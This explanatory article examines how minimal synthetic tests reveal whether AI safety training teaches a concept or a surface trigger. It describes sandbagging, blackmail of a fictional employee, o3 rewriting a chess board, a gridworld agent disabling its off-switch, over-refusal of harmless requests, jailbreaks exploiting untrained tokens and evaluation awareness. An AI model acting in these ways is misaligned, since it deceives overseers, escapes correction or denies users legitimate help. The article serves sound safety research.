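# Minimal synthetic tasks as tests of safety training in frontier AI models

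## How safety training can teach a trigger in place of a concept

Minimal synthetic tasks are small artificial exercises that researchers use to find out what rule an AI model follows. In AI safety, they are used to check the results of safety training, which is any training meant to make a model behave safely. Developers hope that this training will teach the model a concept, such as "do not help with harm" or "keep secrets". But if a superficial feature of the training examples, such as a word or a format, always accompanied the concept, the model can score well by responding to the feature without learning the concept. Its behaviour then looks right as long as the two occur together.

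A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The model learns from examples rather than from rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes how training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance on the examples improves. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a threat, so developers train it further to act as an assistant, in a later stage that includes safety training.

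In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers and adjust the weights until the model gives similar ones. They can also have people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, then train a second model, the preference model, to predict those picks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection among the tasks of paid crowd workers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader (often the preference model, sometimes a fixed rule) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies combine these methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence Anthropic uses, which starts with machine-written documents about the company's "constitution" for its models, moves to example answers to difficult questions, and ends with reinforcement learning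 on varied tasks.

Underneath, each method improves a number. Supervised fine-tuning lowers a loss, which measures how far the model's answers fall short of the desired ones. For training a model to refuse harmful requests, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the total as

α · (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers),

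where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Harm itself appears nowhere in the formula. It contains only requests and the answers that somebody paired with them, and training has to extract from those pairs whatever the refused requests had in common.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer wants an office assistant to withhold secrets and to answer questions about everything else. Every secret in the training data bears the word "confidential", because the company stamps its files that way, and no public item bears it. The developer has in mind the rule "withhold if the information is secret". The rule "withhold if the word appears" gives the same answer on every training example, so the two rules have exactly the same training loss. Crossing secrecy with the word gives four kinds of case:

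| | "Confidential" present | "Confidential" absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | In the training data. Both rules withhold. | Missing from the training data. The secrecy rule withholds, the word rule discloses. |
| **Public** | Missing from the training data. The secrecy rule answers, the word rule withholds. | In the training data. Both rules answer. |

In this example, the intended concept is secrecy, the property the developers want the behaviour to depend on. The word is a trigger, a surface feature that sets off the trained behaviour whether or not the concept applies. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a trigger and fits the training data as well as the intended concept does.

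Only the two crossed cells, the unstamped secret and the stamped public item, can separate the rules. More stamped secrets would not help, however many were added. Both crossed cells are needed to identify what the model has learned, because two other rules also fit the training data. The rule "withhold if the item is secret or stamped" fails only on the stamped public item, and "withhold if the item is secret and stamped" fails only on the unstamped secret. A tester who tries only one crossed cell can therefore mistake one of these mixed rules for the concept.

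In general terms, let x be a prompt, z the label that says which kind of answer is right, c(x) the intended property and φ(x) a surface feature. If φ(x) = c(x) on every training example, then any rule g that turns a feature into an answer has the same average loss whether it reads φ(x) or c(x), and minimising the loss gives no ground for preferring either. Perfect agreement is not necessary. The mutual information I(φ(x); z) measures how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best average loss attainable from φ(x) alone is H(z) − I(φ(x); z), where H(z) is the uncertainty about the label before one looks at the prompt. Two features with equal mutual information thus allow equally low loss. (A rule that reads both can do better still if the two mislead on different examples. Where they coincide, as in the office, it gains nothing.)

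*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states a stronger condition, I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(semantic intent(x); z), for models fine-tuned to reject prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in text that a model processes. Under that condition, the surface feature predicts the label far better than the intent does, so training favours the shortcut. When the two predict the label equally well, training could favour either. The surface feature can be a word, but it can also be an instruction's position. For example, safety training also tries to teach the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system instructions outrank developer, user and tool text when they conflict. If the higher-ranking instruction always comes first in the training prompts, the model can learn to follow the first instruction instead of the higher-ranking one.

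When two generalizations fit the fine-tuning data equally well, something other than the loss must determine which one the model learns, and earlier training is one candidate. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, chosen to fit a taste for affordable things and a taste for American things equally well. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. After identical fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

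When training examples fit two motives equally well, a few examples that distinguish between them can change which one the model acts on. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), who count underdetermined training data among the reasons post-training fails, trained a model to assign ships to trade routes in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In all 8,192 examples, obeying a charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. A model trained earlier on documents about the charter followed it in 90% of test cases where the two motives conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which profit won out over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. These 164 examples could outweigh the thousands of others because only they distinguished between the two motives.

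### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

The standard check in machine learning is a held-out test, in which developers set aside a random part of the data, train the model on the rest and measure its performance on the part they set aside. This test can expose a model that has only memorised its examples, but it cannot expose one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split reproduces the same correlation in the test data. If every secret in the collection is stamped, every secret in the test will be stamped too.

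Researchers had already identified this problem in earlier systems, mostly image classifiers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing once the researchers controlled for location. At least three rules fitted the training data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on new images from the same source, known as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, cannot distinguish these rules. Distinguishing them requires out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. The network relied on location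 because of its design; a convolutional network, whose structure makes it largely insensitive to where an object appears, could not have done so.

In the same year, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. Their simplest case is a simulated epidemic. Early infection counts fix only the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a patient stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same growth rate and fit the early counts equally well, but their predicted peaks can differ by orders of magnitude. The starting value that the researchers chose for D determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

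D'Amour and colleagues distinguished this from an older worry, the "≫" case, in which the misleading feature predicts the training labels better than the intended one. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, which may have reflected things the doctors knew that the photograph didn't show. In the office example, the two features predict the labels equally well, so a good rule exists that performs just as well in training, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

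The logic of these papers holds for any learner, but how often current language models learn a shortcut has to be measured. Pretraining has already exposed them to countless uses of ideas like secrecy and harm, so they may learn the concept as easily as the word. Shortcuts do occur in safety filters, the separate models that screen prompts and answers. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that these filters often rely on keywords that correlate with the training labels, and that they perform significantly worse when the distribution of keywords shifts. Real training sets also have empty cells. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited a training set for safety filters and found that none of its 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts was labelled "harmful".

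A test can also become less useful if developers train on material that resembles it. Kutasov and colleagues had a test that placed a model in a fictional dilemma where it could use blackmail or sabotage to reach its goal. They generated many similar dilemmas and trained a model to act well in them, and the rate of bad behaviour on the test fell. Misalignment did not fall on separate automated audits, which did not resemble the new examples, so the training had mainly made the original test less informative.

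### The two errors that follow

A model that follows the word rule makes one mistake in each crossed cell. On the stamped public item, it withholds what it should give. The counterpart in ordinary safety training is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Xue and colleagues trace it to harmless wording that happened to accompany harmful requests. For example, a request for help with a testimonial video in which actors pose as customers also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", so training ties those phrases to refusal too. To test this, the researchers removed the harmful content from training requests and kept the rest. A model that had refused under 4% of these cleaned requests refused 71% of them after safety training that included harmless examples. The rate dropped to 45% for loose paraphrases that shared less with the original requests, as expected if similarity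 to the training wording contributes to refusal.

Over-refusal alone does not prove that a model has learned a trigger in place of a concept. Anthropic reports that in cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones. A trigger could produce that pattern, but so could greater caution in doubtful cases by a model that understands harm well enough.

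The second mistake is failing to protect an unstamped secret because the trigger is missing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in role-play or some other framing, as "a failure of invariance", because the framing moves the model away from refusal even though the harmful intent is unchanged. Format may matter in the same way. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for Claude 4 was chat without tools, and the model sometimes behaved badly when it used software tools to carry out tasks as an agent. Perhaps the chat format had become a trigger for safe behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that the training had gaps where the model fell back on patterns from pretraining. Both explanations predict the same failure, so distinguishing them would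 require a test that varies only the format.

### Matched pairs and minimal diagnostics

A matched pair is two prompts that differ only in the feature under test. The idea comes from what D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluations, which modify an input in a chosen way and check whether the output changes when it should not. In the office, one pair would ask about the same public fact with and without the stamp, so any change in the answer would be caused by the stamp.

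An inserted word does more than add a trigger, however. It also makes the prompt longer and perhaps odder. In their study of prompt-injection defences, Li and colleagues therefore add a third prompt. Next to the harmless prompt x they set x⁺ᵗ, which contains a word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", and x⁺ʳ, which contains a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. Reliance on the trigger shows up as

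P(reject | x⁺ᵗ) ≫ P(reject | x) ≈ P(reject | x⁺ʳ).

A minimal diagnostic is a small artificial task in which the intended concept and a suspected trigger call for different answers. It deliberately includes cases where only one of the two is present. For example, a tester might give the assistant an invented briefing that contains a canteen menu stamped "confidential", with a note that the same menu hangs in the public lobby, and an unstamped merger plan that only the board may know about. The note is needed because a stamp is fair evidence of secrecy in most offices, and without the note a model that understood the concept perfectly might reasonably withhold the menu.

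Because a minimal synthetic task is so bare, a clear result on it raises the question of external validity, which is how far the finding holds for other models, tasks and settings. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change its behaviour. If safe behaviour comes to depend on a task looking like a test, that appearance can act as a trigger.

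Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour. That fits two results reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently. A model that recognises a test may therefore still give an honest result, but an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot easily tell whether it has. The same paper cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the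 model appeared to have recognised the evaluation.

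## What a result from a toy setup can and cannot establish

Suppose the office assistant withholds the canteen menu because it is stamped "confidential". The tester has learned what one model did with one invented briefing, but usually wants to conclude something about real offices, other models or the training method. Social scientists face the same problem when they run a small experiment to learn about schools or hospitals. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes every experiment by its units, treatments, observations and settings. In the office test, the unit is a model, the treatment is the stamp, the observation is a grader's decision that the answer counts as withholding, and the setting is a short chat about a fictional company.

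A conclusion from such a test can go wrong in three ways. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference. The extra word also makes the prompt longer, so the length may have caused it instead. Construct validity concerns whether the tester's general terms fit what happened in the test. If the model withheld the menu because it took the stamp as an order from the employer, "reliance on a trigger" is the wrong name. External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds when the units, treatments, observations or settings change, for example in a larger model or a fifty-page email thread. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel show formally that a general causal claim needs assumptions of all three kinds.

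Random sampling would be the cleanest way to support the wider claim, but nobody has a list of all the prompts or training runs to draw from. Shadish and colleagues find that working scientists instead rely on five kinds of reasoning. They look for surface similarities between the study and its target, set aside differences that do not matter, look for differences that do, interpolate or extrapolate from the values they tested, and explain how the effect comes about. A tester who has tried briefings of one page and fifty pages can interpolate to twenty with some confidence, but five hundred pages would be an extrapolation.

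Surface comparison is the easiest of these, but it can mislead. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, argues that whether results generalise depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting than on its everyday realism. By analogy, adding a convincing company letterhead to the office test would do little to make its results generalise if the model processed the briefing as a reading-comprehension exercise.

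### Four claims and the evidence each needs

The weakest claim a toy setup can support is that a failure can occur. One sound case is enough, however contrived the setup, because the claim is not about frequency. But the case must actually be an instance of the failure. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and observers took this as evidence of language. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing.

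Summerfield and colleagues see a similar gap in a well-known study of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. That result fits equally well with the simpler hypothesis that models tend to follow instructions. It establishes that a model can underperform on request, but showing that models do so unprompted would require running the test without the request.

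A claim about mechanism needs an experiment that changes the suspected cause and holds the rest fixed, and some knowledge of the background conditions, because most causes work only in combination. In an example from Shadish and colleagues, a match starts a forest fire only if there is oxygen and dry leaves. They also describe Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in one Boston laboratory. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drug shipped from Boston, until they travelled there and learned how to store, handle and inject it. Similarly, a stamp might cause withholding only when the system prompt mentions company policy, and a tester who never varied the system prompt would miss that condition.

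Even a mechanism that is well established in the toy task may not cause a similar failure elsewhere. The forum post *On model organisms* (2026) gives the example of mouse strains used to study cancer. The mice are typically young and healthy, whereas human patients are often old and have weak immune systems, so their cancers can look alike but differ in ways that matter for treatment. To find out whether the stamp explains a deployed assistant's over-refusals, a tester would need matched pairs built from that assistant's own prompts.

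For claims about a training method, the unit of analysis is the training run, so ten thousand prompts put to one trained model still count as one case. If the procedure is underspecified, the next run may produce a different predictor. Showing that a method tends to produce a shortcut therefore requires several models trained with it, from different starting points and on different data, and comparison models trained another way. Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, similarly places more confidence in a behaviour that recurs across models built in independent ways.

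Scaling up can also change the treatment. After research on the benefits of small classes, Tennessee and California cut class sizes statewide. They then needed many new teachers during a shortage, and some of the new hires may have been less qualified than the teachers in the experiment. A method that works in a small, clean training run may change similarly once a developer combines it with a dozen other training stages. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials on people who use AI, recommends treating a single study as informative about only one configuration.

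The most demanding claim is about how often a deployed model fails. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of real requests that belong to each kind, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the model's chances of failing on them, then

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A toy test can at best estimate how often a model fails on one kind of request. It doesn't measure how common any kind of request is in actual use. If a model wrongly withholds 80% of stamped public items, and such items make up one request in 10,000, they account for 8 failures per 100,000 requests. The same 80% rate would be a serious defect in an office that stamped half its public files.

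Summerfield and colleagues apply this reasoning to a widely reported experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. Its designers say they ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore showed that the model could produce blackmail, but gave little indication of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

### The case for simple tests

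*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, introduced a set of environments for testing reinforcement learning agents. The agent moves one cell at a time on a board of at most ten cells by ten. Each environment gives the agent a reward and also scores it with a hidden performance function, which captures what the designers want. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point per step. Its path crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of halting it for the rest of the episode, and a detour leads to a button that disables the halting. Pressing the button gives the highest expected reward, but the designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

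Leike and colleagues proposed toy environments as "minimal safety checks". They argued that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small board is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is far harder. They added that simple environments have fewer confounding factors that could account for a result.

The argument holds only if the complex setting contains the difficulty of the simple one and adds others. This is plausible for the off-switch. The agent disables the switch because its reward leaves out something the designers care about, and reward functions for real tasks leave things out too. The argument doesn't hold when the cause of the agent's failure exists only in the toy setup. One could object, for instance, that the agent had no means of learning what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues conceded that the failure of their two standard learning algorithms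 on these problems was "to be expected", since neither had a mechanism for handling them. They replied that real systems will also face misspecified rewards, and that algorithms can be designed to cope with them.

Passing a toy test establishes less than failing one. Leike and colleagues note that each performance function is specific to its environment and may not carry over to other versions of the same problem. An algorithm could therefore solve every test environment and still be unsafe elsewhere. A commenter on Ward's post makes the same point about models with planted flaws, which can show that a failure mode exists but not that it doesn't.

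In psychology, Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) defended artificial experiments more generally against critics who dismissed laboratory findings because of biased samples or unnatural settings. He argued that experimenters often do not intend to generalise to real life. Instead, they are testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. An artificial finding can also be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does.

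Mook's reasoning fits a minimal diagnostic closely. Suppose a developer holds that the office assistant withholds items because they are secret. Stamping an item the model knows to be public should then make no difference. If the stamp does change the answer, the developer's account is wrong as it stands, even if nobody stamps public items in practice. The artificial setup makes this test possible, because in natural office files the stamp and the secrecy nearly always occur together. Mook adds that artificial conditions can even strengthen a generalisation. If the assistant protects an unstamped merger plan in a bare prompt, with no legal footer or worried colleague to hint at secrecy, that is stronger evidence that it responds to secrecy itself than a success in a realistic prompt full of such hints.

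This defence covers claims that a failure can occur and claims about its mechanism, but not estimates of how often the failure occurs in real life. One failed prediction also doesn't settle what the model has learned, since the developer can revise the account to "withhold if the item is secret or if the employer has marked it so". Shadish and colleagues regard such revisions as a normal part of research and still think the test is worthwhile, because each revision tends to be small and leads to a new prediction.

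### How a simple test can mislead

A weak model may fail because the task is too hard for it. If it cannot work out from the briefing that the menu hangs in the lobby, we learn nothing from its answer about how it treats secrecy or stamps. Inability can also be mistaken for deviousness. In a study of chess-playing models, the researchers counted unexpected moves as "hacking" the game, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may just have played badly. They accept the finding for one model, OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

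To rule out misreading, researchers can add a control question that requires the same reading without the conflict, such as where the menu hangs. A model that answers it correctly and still withholds the menu has failed for some other reason. The gridworlds contain a similar control. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well, so an inability to navigate the board does not explain their unsafe behaviour.

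Ambiguity is a danger with strong models as well. When two instructions in a prompt conflict, following either one may be reasonable. Many scheming experiments tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then to shut down, and the researchers report any hesitation as resistance. Summerfield and colleagues suggest rebuilding such a test around desserts, where the model is told to recommend one dessert but is also given information that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts, the original result reflects conflicting instructions and has little to do with survival.

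Wording that should be irrelevant can also have large effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes models whose choices in moral dilemmas often reversed when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Trivial changes to prompt format, such as extra spaces, have shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A minimal task has very few words, so each one matters more than it would in a long document. Testers can word the same item in many ways and check that the result holds, and they can ask people who don't know the hypothesis what the right answer is.

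Larger models may also learn different rules from the same training. If so, a shortcut in a small model is weak evidence about a frontier model. To find out whether the small model is a good stand-in, a tester seems to need the same facts about the large model that are missing. Philosophers of biology have studied this problem in animal research. *Models and mechanisms* proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out a mechanism in the animal and compare it with the human one, mainly at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which draws on the development of statins, concludes that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

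"Toy" can describe the model or the task. A toy task can run on a full-sized model, so testers can often give it to a frontier model directly instead of inferring that model's behaviour from a small one's. Experiments on training usually still depend on that inference, because few researchers can afford to retrain a frontier model several times.

Another problem with testing the frontier model directly is that it may recognise the test. Leike and colleagues considered this problem in 2017. They compared it with the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test, and built a board on which stepping on one cell brings a penalty only if a supervisor is present. An artificial task may be easier to recognise than a real one. This mainly makes passes less reliable as evidence, because a model that behaves badly even when it recognises a test has still behaved badly.

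The most sweeping objection is that experiments on current models provide almost no evidence about stronger systems that do not yet exist. The forum essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that the word "AI" covers two subjects. Older worries were about powerful agents that model the world as well as people do and act on it to pursue alien values, while current experiments study whatever today's training methods produce. Assuming that the two overlap requires a strong claim about how intelligence works, and the essay finds little evidence for that claim. On a blunter version of this view, findings from models with planted flaws will not carry over even to moderately stronger systems.

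This objection does not apply to a minimal diagnostic of a model now in use, because the model tested is the model of concern. Anyone who treats a clean result today as reassurance about a much more capable successor still faces it. Testers can partly avoid that extrapolation by running the task again on each new model, but they would still lack evidence about the first system able to defeat the test. For that they would need a theory of how training produces a model's rules, which small experiments can inform but not replace.

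### How far a pass or a failure should move a belief

A test can be informative without resembling its target. Laboratories once used the frog *Xenopus* to detect pregnancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that the frogs were useful because they reacted to human hormones, although they were not models of human reproduction. The value of such a test, like that of a minimal diagnostic, depends on how often it comes out positive when the condition is present and how often it does so when the condition is absent.

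Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model relies on a trigger. Call the model flawed if it does and sound if it does not. A flawed model fails the test with probability 0.80, and a sound one with probability 0.20, perhaps because it misreads the briefing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is flawed, given that it failed, is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

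For a pass, the corresponding figure is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10.

A failure thus doubles the probability that the model is flawed, and a pass cuts it to a third. If flawed models sometimes recognise the test and behave well, so that only 40% of them fail, a failure raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.46 and a pass lowers it only to 0.24. The table adds two cases with the same starting probability.

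| Situation | Flawed models that fail | Sound models that fail | Probability of a flaw after a failure | Probability of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Flawed models recognise the test | 40% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Recognition makes sound models more careful too | 40% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prompts are ambiguous or too hard | 80% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.18 |

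If both flawed and sound models behave more carefully when they recognize a test, a failure can be as strong evidence of a flaw as it was in the original test, but a pass remains weak evidence of soundness. Ambiguous or overly hard prompts mainly weaken the evidence from failures. They make so many sound models fail that a failure barely moves the estimated probability of a flaw from 0.30, although a pass still lowers it noticeably. If flawed and sound models failed equally often, neither result would be evidence either way, however striking the transcripts. The gridworlds argument therefore holds only for tests that sound systems seldom fail.

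The starting estimate also matters. If the tester had begun at 5%, a failure on the original test would have raised the probability to only 0.17. For a tester who began at 30%, a second failure on an independent test of the same quality would raise the probability from 0.63 to 0.87. The second failure would add much less if both items shared a confusing sentence, because they would not be independent.

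Estimating the two rates requires models already known to be flawed or sound. Researchers can make flawed ones by training models to rely on the trigger, and sound ones by training others on data that include the stamped public items and the unstamped secrets. The estimates carry over to an ordinary model only if a planted shortcut shows up in the test in the same way as one that arose by accident. They are also imprecise when only a few models are tested. If 8 of 10 flawed models fail, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 49% to 94%. With the other rate fixed at 20%, the chance that a failing model relies on the trigger could then be anywhere from 51% to 67%.

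## Experiments with artificial training data

Researchers can most reliably produce a model that relies on a known shortcut by writing all of its training data themselves. They then know which features occur together, can gradually weaken a correlation, and can add examples that ordinary data lack, in which one feature appears without the other.

### Old skills beneath new behaviour

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or only changes how it uses the ones it has. They trained small transformers on strings of letters produced by a formal grammar. Pretraining mostly trained the models to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and fine-tuning then trained them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning strings, *b* occurred exactly once more than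 *a*, so a model could get those right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

The researchers varied the share of fine-tuning strings with this correlation from zero to 100%. They also varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that involved counting *b*, from 0.1% to 30%. Models with almost no practice counting *b* generally did well only on test strings that kept the correlation. Models with more practice learned to count *b* itself, even when the correlation held in 80% of the fine-tuning strings. As in the cheese and shipping experiments, the outcome depended on what the model had already learned and on the minority of examples that distinguished the two rules.

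Fine-tuning also left the old skill largely in place. Where a model had taken the shortcut, deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the network's processing units, could make it count *a* well again. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing skill a "wrapper". They found a similar effect in models that write short children's stories. One model had learned to write plot twists and then to avoid them, and another had never seen a twist. Before further training, both put twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%, although the second had caught up by 3,000 steps.

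A model can stop showing a behaviour without losing the ability behind it. A test that repeats the training cases cannot show whether the ability is gone.

### A toy version of refusal

Whether a request is harmful often depends on a combination of words. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and a request for the history of bombs are not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built artificial requests with this property. Each consists of tasks, which take the place of words like "design", and an object, which takes the place of "cycle" or "bomb". A task is a token that stands for a fixed way of replacing each symbol with another, and the object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a grammar.

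The objects came in two classes, one mostly safe and one mostly unsafe. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, two were safe with either class, two were unsafe with either, and six were safe with one class only. A model that used only the object's class would therefore be right for eight of the ten tasks, and to do better it had to use the task and object together. The model had to carry out the replacements if the request was safe and output a "null" symbol, which stood for a refusal, if it was unsafe.

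The researchers compared three methods of safety training on a model with about three million parameters. Supervised fine-tuning minimises ℓ(y⁺), the loss on the preferred answer. Unlearning minimises ℓ(y⁺) − γℓ(y⁻), where ℓ(y⁻) is the loss on the rejected answer and γ sets how strongly the model is pushed away from it. Direct preference optimisation also uses both answers, but measures each loss relative to its value before safety training.

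On new requests from the same source, all three methods gave accuracies above 98% for safe requests and above 99% for unsafe ones. The researchers had also left two task tokens out of safety training. Each had exactly the same function as a token that safety training included, much as one request can appear in two languages. When an unsafe request contained one of the omitted tokens, the models carried it out with an accuracy between 92% and 100%. The models had learned to refuse based on the specific tokens they saw in safety training, and the test on new requests from the same source did not reveal this.

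Because the model was small, the researchers could also look in its weights for the cause of the refusals. Safety training had slightly changed the layers they studied. The change mostly added outputs in directions that a layer had hardly used before, and it affected unsafe requests but barely affected safe ones. As a result, the two kinds of request formed separate clusters in the model's internal activity. Adversarial requests that got past the refusal produced activity similar to that of safe requests, and the weight change barely affected them either. When the researchers made the weight change larger in the model trained by supervised fine-tuning, the weakest of the three methods, that model resisted adversarial requests better and still handled safe ones. This supports the view that the weight change caused the refusals.

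Jain and colleagues rechecked some of these claims on Meta's openly released Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion), using 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests in plain English. In both, the safety-trained version sorted the requests into clusters. For Llama-2, they also confirmed that the weight change pointed in largely new directions and that the activity for unsafe requests had shifted more. However, Meta had not released a version with instruction training alone, so they compared the raw pretrained model with the finished chat model. This comparison mixes the effects of instruction training with those of safety training.

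The Llama clusters are also harder to interpret. The unsafe requests include "hijack airplanes" and "steal money", and the safe ones include "write story" and "teach french", so a model could separate them by vocabulary alone. In the toy data, by contrast, a model had to use both the task and the object to get every request right. The Llama results show that safety-trained models sort requests internally, but not whether they sort by harm or by harmful-sounding words.

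### From sentence patterns to large models

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a shortcut first with artificial data and then in large commercial models. They suspected that the trigger was the sentence pattern, meaning the order of parts of speech such as adverb, verb and proper noun. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both when asked where Paris is located and when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern.

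Their training set contained 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France, drawn from a database derived from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The researchers fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models, and tested each fact in its usual pattern and in one from another subject. Accuracy fell with the other subject's pattern, from 0.93 to 0.42 in the model with 1 billion parameters, from 0.92 to 0.51 at 7 billion, and from 0.94 to 0.40 at 13 billion, so larger models were no less prone to the shortcut.

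Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the usual pattern left accuracy at 0.90 or higher, which suggests that the models made little use of the words' meanings. But random words in the same pattern lowered accuracy to 0.24 or less, so the pattern alone was not enough for high accuracy.

A weakness of the design is that the researchers worded every statement as a vague association, like "Paris has a fundamental association with France", to avoid revealing the subject. If the data held both a birthplace and an occupation for some person, only the sentence pattern showed which of the two the statement was about. A model that relied on the pattern was then using the best information it had, so part of the drop may reflect how the researchers wrote the data.

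Shaib and colleagues then devised a test for finished models. They took prompt templates from a public collection of instruction data. For each item, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then reworded the templates with synonyms, antonyms, paraphrases or random words. A model that understands the task should do well on synonyms and paraphrases whether or not the template is familiar. One that relies on sentence patterns should do well on familiar templates, even with antonyms, and badly on unfamiliar ones. The table gives accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar templates, in that order, for judging the sentiment of tweets and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

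| Model | Sentiment, synonyms | Sentiment, antonyms | Inference, synonyms | Inference, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 |

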